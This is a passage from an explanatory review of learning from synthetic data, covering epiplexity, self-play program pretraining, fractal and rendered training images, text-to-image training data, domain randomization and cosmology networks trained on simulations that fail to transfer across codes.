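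Finzi and colleagues infer that the direct networks learned more and more about moving patterns and their collisions, while the step-by-step networks learned the rule itself. They base this on description lengths rather than on inspecting what the networks represent, so the evidence indicates that the direct networks stored much more than the rule, but not which patterns they stored. The researchers also consider the sudden drop unusual, and for natural data they expect more computation to reveal more structure at any realistic scale.

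### Unforeseen consequences and omitted facts

The data processing inequality holds for every learner, including one with little computing power. The reply from Finzi and colleagues is consistent with it because they measure something other than Shannon information. By Shannon's measure, someone who knows a deterministic rule has no uncertainty about what follows from it. Working out a consequence therefore counts as gaining zero bits, so a limit on bits does not prevent a learner from doing it.

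The inequality does apply to facts that the generator leaves out. Let W be such a fact, and suppose the synthetic data D are independent of it. Then I(W; D) = 0, so I(W; Z) = 0 for any Z that a network computes from D, regardless of the network's size or how long it trains.

A network trained on the output of a solar system simulator built on Newton's laws could discover a stable arrangement of orbits that the programmer never thought of, because the arrangement follows from those laws. But Mercury's actual orbit rotates by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's laws predict, an effect that general relativity explains. The simulator does not produce this effect, so a network can learn it only from observations or from a simulator built on different laws.

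Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, make a similar distinction, but are much more sceptical about models that train on their own output. They argue that extra computation can expose what fixed data already imply, while new evidence has to come from observation, experiment or an independent check. They illustrate this with a search for a mark hidden in one of n positions. Suppose there are 1,024 positions, so locating the mark provides 10 bits of information. A learner who checks half of them finds the mark half the time and gains all 10 bits. Otherwise, the learner has halved the possibilities and gains one bit. The average gain is 5.5 bits, and further searching can raise it to at most 10.

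A network trained on synthetic data from a broad generator, as TabPFN is, can learn how to use real data. It can then pick up facts that the generator omitted, but only if the real data contain them.

Epiplexity does not measure whether a consequence is new to people. Rule 54's output would have the same epiplexity even if researchers had already catalogued every pattern in it. Epiplexity also depends on what the learner starts with. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that a simulated crisis can teach a risk model a great deal, but that the epiplexity can fall sharply if the learner also receives the simulator's code. The theory removes one argument that discovery from synthetic data is impossible, but an actual discovery would require a consequence that the designer, who has the code, had not worked out.

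### Training on programs alone

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, 2026) tested how much a network can learn about natural data without training on any. They started with two transformers whose parameters were random. One generated short programs in a minimal language that can express any computation. The other, the learner, was trained to predict the programs' output one byte at a time.

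The program writer earns a reward when an output would push the learner's parameters further along their recent path. The researchers first considered rewarding outputs that were hard to predict, but a program can produce those by inserting random bytes. The reward they chose should be small both for random output and for output the learner has already mastered.

They then tested the learner on natural data. Its predictions of text, images, speech and melodies all improved steadily as the two networks trained for longer. Natural data affected training only indirectly, through settings such as the learning rate, which the researchers chose using prediction errors on web text and DNA.

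Two comparisons suggest what caused the improvement. The learner improved much more slowly when the researchers drew programs at random from the same language, with shorter ones more likely. When they trained it on sequences from hand-designed grammars, which resemble the nested structure of sentences, it did better on text and code but considerably worse on images, music and speech. The grammar designer's assumptions helped with data that fitted them and made the training less useful for other data.

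The program writer also found structure that nobody had asked for. By round 512, it had produced a program for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The researchers found no such program among 164 million random ones. People have known the sequence for centuries, so the program writer rediscovered a named pattern.

Cowsik and colleagues explain their results by dividing what a model learns from natural data into universal structure and contingent information. Universal structure, such as copying, recursion and nesting, is common to many processes, and computation alone can supply it. Contingent information is the facts about one particular world, which have to come from contact with that world. Their networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unclear how far the improvement would continue in larger ones.

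Language models that set their own exercises often stop improving much sooner than this theory requires. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, describe systems that plateau or decline after a few rounds, including one that tended to set tasks whose answer was the input. They argue that the exercises must remain neither too easy nor too hard as the model improves, and that a system with no outside source will eventually run out of things to learn.

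### Whether more structure means better performance

Epiplexity measures the amount of structure, regardless of its content. Finzi and colleagues state that a higher value does not guarantee better results on any specific task, because a model may learn a great deal that is not useful for the task.

For example, they trained networks on the same collection of human chess games in two formats, one giving the moves and then the final position, and the other giving the position first. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, and the position-first format had higher epiplexity. They then trained both kinds of network further on two new tasks, with 50,000 examples for each. Both did equally well at solving chess puzzles, but the networks trained with the position first were significantly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

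A model may also fail to use complexity in its training data. *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (2026) examines models trained on artificial databases with linked tables, such as customers and their orders. It concludes that a model learns to follow a link, however elaborate, only if the other table contains information that helps with the prediction and is missing from the current row.

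Finzi and colleagues suggested that data with higher epiplexity should help models generalise out of distribution, that is, to data from a different process. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), who include two of the original researchers, call this hypothesis "largely untested". They trained a separate language model on each of five text collections and compared each collection's estimated epiplexity with its model's average score on seven tasks. The correlation was high (0.88) but rests on only five points.

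Su and colleagues also tried to generate better synthetic text. They started a generator and a learner as copies of GPT-2, an older language model, and rewarded the generator for text that raised the epiplexity of the learner's training data. After further training on seven language tasks, the learner averaged 76.7, compared with 73.9 for GPT-2 without the synthetic text. But a learner trained on text from an unchanged copy of GPT-2 averaged 76.0, and the researchers acknowledge that such differences are small compared with the variation between runs. When both networks started with random parameters, the synthetic text made essentially no difference.

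GPT-2's output could pass on patterns from the real text it had trained on, but a random network had no such patterns to pass on. The learner in the experiment by Cowsik and colleagues also started untrained, but it trained on the output of programs, and running those programs could create structure that neither network yet contained.

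## Experiments in vision with computer-made images

Researchers can test the confinement claim directly in computer vision by training a network on computer-made pictures and evaluating it on real photographs. They have used pictures drawn by short formulas, scenes rendered from three-dimensional models, and images from text-to-image models.

Most of these experiments score networks on categories that people have named, such as dog breeds or aircraft models. A high score can show that synthetic images taught a network something useful for recognising real ones, even something the synthetic images never depicted. But the score does not identify which patterns the network used, so it cannot establish that the network found one people have not named.

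### Pictures drawn by formula

Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training without Natural Images*, trained networks on fractals, shapes whose patterns repeat at different scales. They chose fractals because many natural objects, such as leaves, have a similar structure. Their dataset, FractalDB, comes from a short program:

1. Choose between two and eight transformations at random. Each one moves a point on the plane according to six random numbers.
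2. Start at some point, apply one of the transformations at random, draw a dot where the point lands, and repeat about 200,000 times.
3. Discard the result if it fills too little of the picture.
4. Otherwise, treat this set of transformations as a category, and make 1,000 different pictures of it by varying the numbers.

The network learns to identify each picture's category, and no one has to label the pictures by hand. It then trains further on photographs, a step known as fine-tuning. Kataoka and colleagues compared this method with starting from random parameters and with first training on ImageNet's photographs.

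| Photographs or drawings used for fine-tuning and testing | No earlier training | Fractals first (10,000 categories) | ImageNet first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 87.6% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 62.7% | 77.3% | 84.6% |
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 49.9% | 50.8% | 50.3% |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 1.1% | 29.2% | 17.5% |

Fractals helped a lot on the smaller datasets, although ImageNet usually helped more with everyday objects. They made less difference when real images were plentiful, adding only about one point on Places365. On ImageNet, the network that started with fractals scored 71.5%, compared with 76.1% for one that started from scratch.

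The network also needed further training on photographs to classify them accurately. A version trained on 1,000 fractal categories reached 93.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when all its layers were fine-tuned. Freezing the early layers, which respond to simple local patterns, reduced accuracy only to 92.0%, but freezing everything except the final classifier reduced it to 49.4%.

*Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (Baradad, Wulff and colleagues, 2021) tested a wider range of programs. One covers the picture with overlapping random shapes. Another produces noise that shares some statistics with photographs, such as the regular way variations in brightness get weaker as the detail gets finer. A third uses an untrained image-generating network, with its random parameters adjusted to produce lines and edges.

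They trained each network by contrastive learning on about 1.3 million pictures per program, froze it, and then fitted a simple classifier to its features using ImageNet's photographs and labels. This is a harder test than fine-tuning because the features cannot adapt to photographs.

| Images used to learn the features | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random parameters) | 4.4% |
| Overlapping shapes | 20.0% |
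| Fractals | 23.9% |
| Noise with the statistics of photographs | 35.3% |
| Untrained image-generating network | 38.1% |
| A mixture of four programs' output | 40.1% |
| Photographs of places | 55.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | 67.5% |

Baradad and colleagues conclude that good synthetic images need diversity and naturalism, meaning some of the structure of real images, but the two often conflicted in their programs. They measured precision, the share of synthetic images that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of real images that the synthetic ones cover. A video game, for example, can look fairly realistic but show only a small part of what photographs show. Across the datasets, accuracy rose with recall (a correlation of 0.83) and fell with precision (−0.67), although precision helped slightly among datasets with equal recall.

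The network develops its own feature detectors because it has to tell the pictures apart. The programs that draw the pictures contain none. Baradad and colleagues found that networks trained on noise learned a variety of complex features. But the designer's choices still affect which features a network learns. When the program drew only upright squares, the network's features responded only to horizontal and vertical structure.

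Variety also seems to matter more than the number of pictures. *Scaling Backwards* (2024) describes a set of 1,000 fractal images that works about as well for pre-training as FractalDB's million. Salehi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Structural Patterns for Improved Neural Network Pre-training*, suspect that fractals still lack realistic texture and colour. They copied the visual style of about 7,000 real photographs onto 100,000 fractals, which reduced a standard measure of the difference between the fractals and ImageNet from 0.162 to 0.120.

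### A warm-up without any pictures

In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) started training a network with sequences of brackets, which, unlike fractals, have no visual content. A short program writes sequences such as "( [ ] ) < >", using 64 kinds of bracket and always closing the most recently opened bracket first. It then hides half of the closing brackets. To fill them in, the network must keep track of which brackets are open and in what order.

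The network is a vision transformer, which normally cuts a photograph into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. For the warm-up, Shinnick and colleagues skipped that step and gave each kind of bracket symbol a fixed random list of numbers. They then discarded these lists and trained the network on ImageNet as usual.

The warm-up used 3.8 million sequences, about 1% of the number of training examples in the ImageNet stage. It raised final accuracy from 77.49% to 79.21%. With the warm-up, the network could also match the original accuracy with 28% fewer image examples. These examples include repeats, since ordinary training goes through ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million photographs about 300 times. The experiment therefore shows that the warm-up reduces the amount of training needed, but not that researchers could collect 28% fewer photographs.

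Tests with a smaller network on CIFAR-100 help to identify what mattered.

| Warm-up | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.5% |
| Nested brackets | 72.0% |
| Brackets that can cross, as in "( [ ) ]" | 70.1% |
| A random sequence followed by its exact copy | 66.4% |
| Nested brackets with the order shuffled | 67.2% |

Neither learning to copy nor seeing the same symbols in a random order helped. Shinnick and colleagues infer that the network learns general ways of handling nested and distant relationships that it can reuse for images. Most of the benefit came from the later layers. Keeping only the last four of the network's twelve layers from the warm-up gave 71.7%, while keeping only the first four gave 68.9%. With fractals, the early layers transferred best.

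The bracket program contains no edges, colours or shapes, so nobody could have designed visual features into its output. This rules out a simple version of the confinement claim, in which data can teach a network only about what the data depicts. The stricter version, in which data can teach only what a designer could have stated beforehand, is harder to rule out, because Shinnick and colleagues predicted before the experiment that abstract sequences would teach mechanisms useful for vision, and they have not identified what the later layers compute. Part of the gain may also come from better starting parameters. A method that uses no warm-up data and only copies a pattern often seen in the parameters of trained transformers reached 78.68%.

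The warm-up also cannot replace photographs. A network trained only on brackets has never received an image, so it has no information about what a dog looks like.

### Domain randomization

Robotics researchers often need a network that works on real camera images without further training. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, wanted a network that could locate a block on a table from a single camera image. Their simulator was crude, so they varied its images enough that a real image might look like one more variation.

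The positions of the objects, the lights, the camera angle and the textures of every surface varied randomly from one training image to the next. The textures were plain colours, gradients and checkerboards, none meant to look real. The images also included up to ten other objects as clutter. On 480 real webcam photographs, the networks located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. A robot using two of the most accurate networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

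*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) expresses the method as a formula. Let x be the properties of a scene that matter for the task, such as an object's position, and let e be those that do not, such as its texture. The simulator turns them into an image o(x, e) with the correct answer y. Training a network f then minimises

L = E_e E_x [ loss( f(o(x, e)), y ) ]

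The two E's stand for averages over randomly chosen values of e and x. If y does not depend on e, training rewards the network for ignoring e.

The designer has to decide which properties go into e. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) defines domain randomisation as randomising the "non-essential aspects" of the training data. Which aspects are essential depends on the task. Randomising colour makes sense for a network that has to find blocks of any colour, but it would ruin one meant to separate ripe tomatoes from green ones.

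Tobin and colleagues also measured what happens when a designer leaves something out. They trained networks without clutter and tested them on real photographs:

| Training images | Average error, object alone | Average error, with clutter |
|---|---|---|
| With clutter | 1.3 cm | 1.8 cm |
| Without clutter | 1.5 cm | 7.2 cm |

The simulator without clutter could not produce the cluttered scenes that the network later had to handle. A designer who tested only on single objects would hardly have noticed the problem. However, the simulator did not need to include every object the robot would meet. In another test, Tobin and colleagues trained a network to find a can of Spam among simple geometric blocks. The robot then picked up the real can in nine of ten attempts, even though the groceries around it had never appeared in training.

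The range of variation also matters, since accuracy dropped significantly when the researchers used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review of the field, reports that later systems choose these ranges partly automatically. OpenAI's 2019 system for a robot hand that manipulates a Rubik's Cube widened them as the controller improved. Another method adjusts the simulator until its simulated movements match recordings from the real robot, so the design again depends partly on natural data.

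### Rendered scenes with exact labels

Rendering software can produce labels that people cannot easily make by hand. It places every surface in the scene, so it can record the exact distance from the camera to the surface at each pixel, as well as the position of every joint in a simulated body. SURREAL, an early dataset of this kind, combined motion-capture recordings with background images to train networks that estimate human poses.

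Depth estimation, or working out distances from a single picture, relies heavily on computer-made images. Laser scanners can measure real distances, but *EfficientDepth* (2025) notes that real depth data are generally sparse. Rendered scenes give a distance for every pixel, which helps a network learn fine details such as thin edges. But a network trained only on rendered scenes may do poorly on real photographs.

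Synthetic images have exact labels only for quantities that someone chose to record. The training data for EfficientDepth included 80,000 images from FaceSynthesis, a collection of synthetic faces. These came without depth values, so the developers had to estimate depth with another model, as they did for photographs.

An endoscopy system from 2026 shows how simulation and unlabelled real images can work together. *Real-time Monocular 2D and 3D Perception of Endoluminal Scenes* (2026) describes a network that estimates distances inside the body, to help control flexible surgical robots. Clinical images come without depth measurements, so the developers proceeded in stages:

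1. They rendered simulated surgical scenes with exact depth labels and trained a first network, the teacher, on them.
2. The teacher did very well on simulated images but often made errors on real clinical ones.
3. They ran the teacher on 25,000 unlabelled clinical images and used its estimates as provisional labels, known as pseudo-labels.
4. They trained a second network, the student, on a mixture of simulated scenes with exact labels and clinical images with pseudo-labels.

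Simulation suits this task because the geometry of distance and perspective is well understood and is the same in a simulated body as in a real one. Wet tissue, glare and other details of appearance are harder to simulate, and the clinical images supply them. The student need not copy the teacher's mistakes, because the exact labels keep correcting its estimates of geometry. The developers also used illumination as a training signal, since an endoscope carries its own light and the brightness of tissue depends partly on its distance from the endoscope.

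Similar methods are now common. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), a survey, describes several systems that train in stages, with synthetic scenes or a teacher model's pseudo-labels in the later stages. In *Depth Anything 3* (2025), a student model trained only on unlabelled images with a teacher's pseudo-labels achieved the best results at the time on standard benchmarks. *BRIDGE* (2025) uses generated images in place of photographs. A teacher trained on one million synthetic images labels 20 million generated ones, and the final network then refines its estimates using exact labels.

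### Training images from text-to-image models

A text-to-image model learns from captioned pictures, mostly from the web, and then produces new pictures to match a written prompt. Human assumptions enter through the training data, the training method and the prompts.

Prompts alone can cause mistakes. Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022), in *Fake it till you make it*, used Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, to make a synthetic copy of ImageNet from its class names. For "papillon", a breed of dog, the model produced pictures of butterflies, because the word is French for butterfly. Adding a dictionary definition to the prompt fixed this. The synthetic pictures also varied less than the real ones, and their objects tended to be in the centre. Lowering the guidance setting, so that the model followed its prompt less closely, made the pictures more varied.

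One might expect newer and better-looking models to make better training data. Adamkiewicz and colleagues, in *When Pretty Isn’t Useful*, tested this with thirteen open models released between 2022 and 2025. For each one, they generated 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes, or 100,000 in total, using only the class name as the prompt. They trained the same type of network, a ResNet-50, on each set from scratch and tested it on real ImageNet photographs. They also tested it on new pictures from the same generator. Seven of the thirteen models show the pattern:

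| Source of training images | Year | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on the same generator's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| SDXL Turbo | 2023 | 10.3% | 99.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
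| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The oldest model gave the best results and the newest gave the worst, but the decline was not steady. Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than its predecessor, and SDXL Turbo, a version built for speed, was almost as poor in 2023 as Qwen-Image was in 2025. The last column shows that the networks had learned their training data well. After training on Qwen-Image's pictures, a network could classify new pictures from that model almost perfectly but recognised only one real photograph in ten.

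The same pictures gave similar results for two other tasks. In object detection, the average precision was 20.2 after training on photographs, 11.9 after training on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.1 after training on images from Qwen-Image. In segmentation, which means marking the exact outline of each object, the standard overlap score was 75.2 with photographs, 49.3 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 images and 12.6 with Qwen-Image images.

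Adamkiewicz and colleagues then looked for causes by separating shape from texture. They trained some networks on depth maps, which show an object's shape but not its texture, and limited others to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show the overall shape. The gap between real and synthetic training data was much smaller with depth maps than with patches. They also filtered the images to keep either broad variations or fine detail, and the gap was larger for fine detail.

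These models lose some fine detail because, to save computation, they generate a compressed version of each picture and then expand it. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues compressed and expanded real photographs with the component from Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy on fine detail alone fell from 51.6% to 37.6%. But accuracy on complete images fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%, and newer models' components gave almost the same result. Compression therefore cannot explain why newer models make worse training data.

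A lack of variety in the generated pictures explains more of the poor accuracy. The researchers measured density, which is high when many generated pictures are close to real ones, and coverage, the share of real photographs that have at least one generated picture nearby. Many of the generators that gave poor accuracy had high density and low coverage. Each picture looked plausible, but together they left out much of what real photographs contain. Many of the newer models' samples show a large, centred object against a plain or blurred background. These results fit the finding of Baradad and colleagues that recall matters more than precision.

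Detailed prompts partly solved the problem. A language model described each real training photograph in two or three sentences, and the generators used these descriptions as prompts. Coverage and accuracy rose, especially for the models that had done worst when prompted with class names, but texture and fine detail barely improved. Much of the added variety came from the real photographs, through their descriptions. Adamkiewicz and colleagues call this a best case, since anyone who has those photographs could train on them directly.

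Another experiment supports the overall result but casts some doubt on the role of texture. In *Mind the Gap Between Synthetic and Real*, Hennicke and colleagues (2024) trained models on 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 87.8% with photographs, 64.8% with images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 40.3% with images from the later version 2.1. They then restyled all the training images as paintings, which removes local texture but keeps overall shapes. The gap between photographs and version 1.4 was 23 points before the change and 25 after it. Depth maps and painted images remove different things, so the two results could both be right, but texture alone is unlikely to account for the gap.

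Hennicke and colleagues also tested which layers of the network synthetic training harms. They trained the first 16 of its 18 layers on synthetic images, froze them, and trained the last two on photographs. Accuracy was only 3.5 points lower than with photographs throughout. Training the 17th layer on synthetic images as well lowered accuracy by another 11.3 points. When they used only an eighth of the photographs, accuracy fell about 7 points below full real training for a network first trained on synthetic images, and about 20 points below it for one trained without them. The network learned useful general features from synthetic images, but its later layers, which combine those features into categories, needed real examples.

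### Generated images compared with their source

Every picture from a text-to-image model derives from the images the model was trained on, so Geng, Hsieh and colleagues asked in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) whether the generator adds anything useful to those images. Earlier studies had often compared synthetic pictures made for a particular task with a general collection of photographs, which gave the synthetic pictures an advantage because they were more relevant to the task.

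To remove that advantage, Geng and colleagues searched LAION-2B, the collection of two billion captioned web images used to train Stable Diffusion. They retrieved images whose captions named the target classes, or that closely matched a description of those classes. They then fine-tuned copies of CLIP, a network that matches images with text, on either retrieved or generated images, keeping only the 30% of each set that best matched their labels.

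The generated images helped most with recognising aircraft models, but the retrieved ones helped far more:

| Fine-tuning images | Accuracy on aircraft models |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| 139,000 generated images | 68.7% |
| 139,000 retrieved images | 82.7% |

Across all five benchmarks, retrieved images did at least as well as the same number of generated ones. Matching the results from 15,000 retrieved images took 500,000 generated ones, and adding generated images to the full retrieved set made the results worse. CLIP had already been trained on the retrieved images as part of LAION-2B, so the benefit came from concentrating on the relevant ones.

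This fits the data processing inequality, which implies that the generator's pictures cannot contain more information about the world than its training data and prompts. The experiment also shows how information gets lost. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but Stable Diffusion often drew the engines or wheels in the wrong arrangement. A network trained on those pictures gets false information about the details that distinguish one aircraft from another.

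To separate the effect of such errors from that of blurring and other visual flaws, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it. This gave the photographs the generator's flaws while keeping most of their content. For aircraft, even light treatment reduced accuracy, but heavily treated photographs that still had the right engines remained better training data than fully generated pictures. So both the flaws and the wrong content contribute to the gap.

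Geng and colleagues made this comparison only for Stable Diffusion, because no other modern text-to-image model had public training images. When a generator's training images are private, researchers cannot retrieve them, and the generator's output may be the only way to benefit from them.

### Where synthetic images match real ones

Some experiments with self-supervised learning had more favourable results. *StableRep* (2023) used Stable Diffusion to make several pictures from each caption and trained a network to give them similar representations. The network learned better features than two standard methods did from real images with the same captions. With text added to the training, a network trained on 20 million synthetic images was more accurate than CLIP trained on 50 million real ones.

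In *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2023) went further by having a language model write the captions as well. In image classification, the resulting network's features were competitive with those of CLIP and DINOv2, a leading self-supervised model trained on photographs. Their claim to use no real data applies only to this final network, because the language model and the image generator had both learned from large amounts of human-made material.

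Geng and colleagues attribute at least part of this success to writing the captions to suit the tasks on which the network would be tested. The method may also have an advantage apart from this targeting, because a generator can produce many different pictures for one caption, while a web photograph usually comes with its own. The network can then learn what those pictures have in common, instead of relying only on cropped or recoloured copies of a single photograph. In this case the generator presents what it has learned in a form that suits the training method, without adding facts about the world.

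Differences in how researchers test the networks also explain some of the disagreement. In the self-supervised experiments, they usually fit a final classifier on real, labelled photographs, which can correct errors in what the network has learned about how a category looks. Adamkiewicz and colleagues allowed no such correction. Hennicke and colleagues cite StableRep's scores on ImageNet as 73.7% with a classifier fitted to real photographs and 34.9% without one. Similarly, Sariyildiz and colleagues found that their synthetic copy of ImageNet was worse than the original for recognising ImageNet's own classes, but the features learned from it did about as well on 15 other datasets.

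Geng and colleagues suggest that generators could be most useful for combinations that are rare or missing in their training images. A model that has learned about zebras and snow might draw a convincing zebra in a snowstorm even if its training set had no such photograph. Retrieval could not supply that picture, though someone would still have to check the generated image for mistakes.

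## Scientific models trained on simulations

To measure the basic properties of the universe, cosmologists train networks on simulated universes whose properties they set themselves, because they can observe only one real universe and don't know its exact properties. They therefore can't check these networks against real examples with known answers, as researchers can when they test a vision network trained on rendered images against labeled photographs.

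### Simulated universes and subgrid physics

Cosmologists often try to estimate two numbers that affect where galaxies form and how they move. The matter density, Ωm, is the share of the universe's energy that consists of matter, about 0.3. The clustering parameter, σ8, measures how strongly matter clumps over distances of roughly 40 million light-years.

The usual method reduces a galaxy survey to a few summary statistics, such as the strength of clustering at each scale. But de Santi, Shao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust field-level likelihood-free inference with galaxies* that nobody knows which statistics keep all the useful information. A network can instead learn from the individual galaxies, if it has thousands of example universes. The CAMELS project supplies these by running many small simulations instead of one large one. In *Learning the Universe with the 2nd Generation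 of CAMELS*, Genel, Jo and colleagues (2026) describe a set of 1,192 simulations, each covering a cube about 240 million light-years wide, with 35 settings that vary from run to run.

These programs calculate gravity and the flow of gas directly, but they cannot follow individual stars. A single element of gas in a typical CAMELS run has the mass of about 19 million suns. *OpenCosmo* (2026), which describes another collection of simulations, notes that the detailed physics cannot come from first principles at the resolution available. Modellers replace the missing processes with formulas that have adjustable settings, known as subgrid physics. IllustrisTNG, one of the main models in CAMELS, includes these:

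- Gas above a chosen density turns into stars at random, at a rate that depends on a chosen timescale.
- Exploding stars drive winds out of galaxies. The launch speed is proportional to the spread of speeds in the surrounding matter, with a chosen minimum.
- A black hole with a chosen starting mass appears in every clump of matter above a chosen size.

Modellers tune these formulas until the simulated galaxies resemble real ones, but more than one set of formulas can achieve this. *Emulator-Based Inference of Cosmological Subgrid Models* (2026) notes that different subgrid assumptions can give the same results for some observable quantities. For other quantities, differences between simulations often come from these assumptions.

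*The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite* (Nagamine, Oku and colleagues, 2026) compares IllustrisTNG with the team's own independent code, CROCODILE. In small and medium-sized clumps of matter, the two agree to within 10% on how efficiently gas becomes stars. In the largest clumps, CROCODILE is up to 2.5 times as efficient. The formulas also affect how matter as a whole clusters. Compared with a simulation of gravity alone, IllustrisTNG reduces small-scale clustering by up to 27%, and CROCODILE by only a few per cent.

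If a network learns its simulator's subgrid formulas along with the cosmology, it should do worse on a simulator that uses different formulas. Cosmologists can measure this by training a network on one simulator and testing it on another.

### The CAMELS-CROCODILE test

Nagamine and colleagues ran this test in September 2026 with a graph network that Genel and colleagues had trained only on IllustrisTNG galaxies. The network treats each galaxy as a point and links it to every neighbour within about 10 million light-years. It takes the galaxies' positions, their speeds along the line of sight and the total number of galaxies, and outputs an estimate and an uncertainty for each of Ωm and σ8.

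The researchers applied the network, without further training, to 201 CROCODILE runs, which vary 26 settings. CROCODILE's supernova formula depends on the density and temperature of nearby gas, whereas IllustrisTNG's winds depend on properties of the wider galaxy. To keep the comparison fair, they selected galaxies using the training set's minimum stellar mass.

They measured the typical error (the root-mean-square difference between estimate and truth) and a quantity called chi-squared:

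χ² = average of [ (true value − estimate) / stated uncertainty ]²

If the network's predicted uncertainties are right, χ² is about 1. A value of 25 means that the errors are typically five times as large as those uncertainties.

| Test data | Error on Ωm | χ² for Ωm | Error on σ8 | χ² for σ8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IllustrisTNG runs kept out of training | 0.035 | – | 0.093 | – |
| All 201 CROCODILE runs | 0.132 | 30 | 0.124 | 25 |
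| The 155 CROCODILE runs with no more galaxies than the largest training example | 0.053 | 4.6 | 0.107 | 22 |

Across all 201 runs, the network did worse than always guessing the average matter density, which would have given an error of about 0.11. In several runs with a true density between 0.35 and 0.5, the network estimated 0.07 to 0.12, and in one case it gave a negative density, which is impossible. The χ² values leave out three extreme runs for each quantity. Including them raises the values to 56 and 265.

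Nagamine and colleagues consider the overconfidence more dangerous than the errors. With real observations, nobody would know the true value, and nothing in the network's output would indicate a problem.

### What went wrong

Most of the error on matter density came from 46 runs that contained more galaxies than any training example. The error on the other 155 runs was 0.053, which implies roughly 0.26 on those 46. The 46 runs tend to have weak supernova feedback, so less gas escapes and more galaxies form. Once the researchers accounted for the number of galaxies, the supernova settings no longer helped predict the network's errors. They conclude that the network failed mainly because it had to extrapolate to larger numbers of galaxies, not because the physics was unfamiliar.

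This does not rule out the subgrid formulas as a cause, because they determine how many galaxies form. IllustrisTNG never produced such crowded universes, so this is misspecification, as with the coin that the generator could not make.

The error on σ8 persists among the 155 runs, so it needs another explanation. One clue comes from a controlled test of the CROCODILE setting that fixes how many star particles each gas particle can produce, a numerical choice with no counterpart in nature. Raising it from one to four, with the cosmology unchanged, increased the number of galaxies from 5,100 to 9,200. The network's estimate of σ8 rose from 0.74 to 0.89, an increase of about 2.5 times its stated uncertainty, and its estimate of Ωm fell from 0.34 to 0.31.

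The network had apparently learned to treat extra galaxies as a sign of stronger clustering. This would also explain why it gave such low estimates of density for the most crowded universes, since it kept responding the same way far outside its training range.

The network did well on 27 runs with CROCODILE's standard settings, with small average errors and χ² of 1.1 for Ωm and 1.4 for σ8. A researcher who tested only those runs would have concluded that the network worked on simulations from a different code. The experiment covers one network and one kind of input, so it does not show how well networks that use maps of matter or gas would do.

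### Networks that transferred better

De Santi and colleagues had more success in 2023 with smaller simulation boxes. They trained a similar graph network on each of three CAMELS models, and the one trained on ASTRID estimated matter density well on the others. They then added each galaxy's stellar mass to the inputs.

| Inputs to the ASTRID-trained network | Error on ASTRID | Error on other simulations | χ² on other simulations |
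|---|---|---|---|
| Positions and speeds | 0.043 | 0.015–0.047 | 0.2–2.4 |
| Positions, speeds and masses of stars | 0.039 | 0.032–0.077 | 2.8–14.2 |

The scores in the first row leave out one ASTRID run and four from another code, Magneticum, on which the network did very badly. The added masses made the network more accurate on the simulator it was trained on and generally less accurate on others, presumably because the mass of stars depends heavily on the subgrid formulas. But some scores improved on Magneticum. De Santi and colleagues warn that anyone who tested only on ASTRID and Magneticum would have wrongly preferred the network with more inputs.

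They attribute the success of the network trained on ASTRID to the wide range of galaxy counts in its runs, from 30 to 5,000, and to its settings, which cause larger changes in some galaxy properties. The networks trained on IllustrisTNG and on a third model, SIMBA, did not transfer. On Magneticum, the IllustrisTNG network predicted densities of about 0.1 to 0.15 even when the true value was 0.5, much like the later failure on CROCODILE.

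The ASTRID network did poorly when given only positions or only speeds. De Santi and colleagues suggest that it learned a physical relation between the two that doesn't depend on how galaxies form. They did not identify the relation in this experiment, so this is only a possible example of a network learning more than its simulator's particular formulas.

Networks can also fail on simulations that have no subgrid physics. Bayer, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *Field-Level Comparison and Robustness Analysis of Cosmological N-Body Simulations*, compared codes that simulate only gravity, without formulas for stars or black holes. They trained an image network on maps of matter from 1,000 runs of the Gadget code. The network worked well on three other codes, but on a fourth, Ramses, its errors exceeded 20% for both Ωm and σ8. The bias was about as large as on IllustrisTNG, which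 includes gas and stars.

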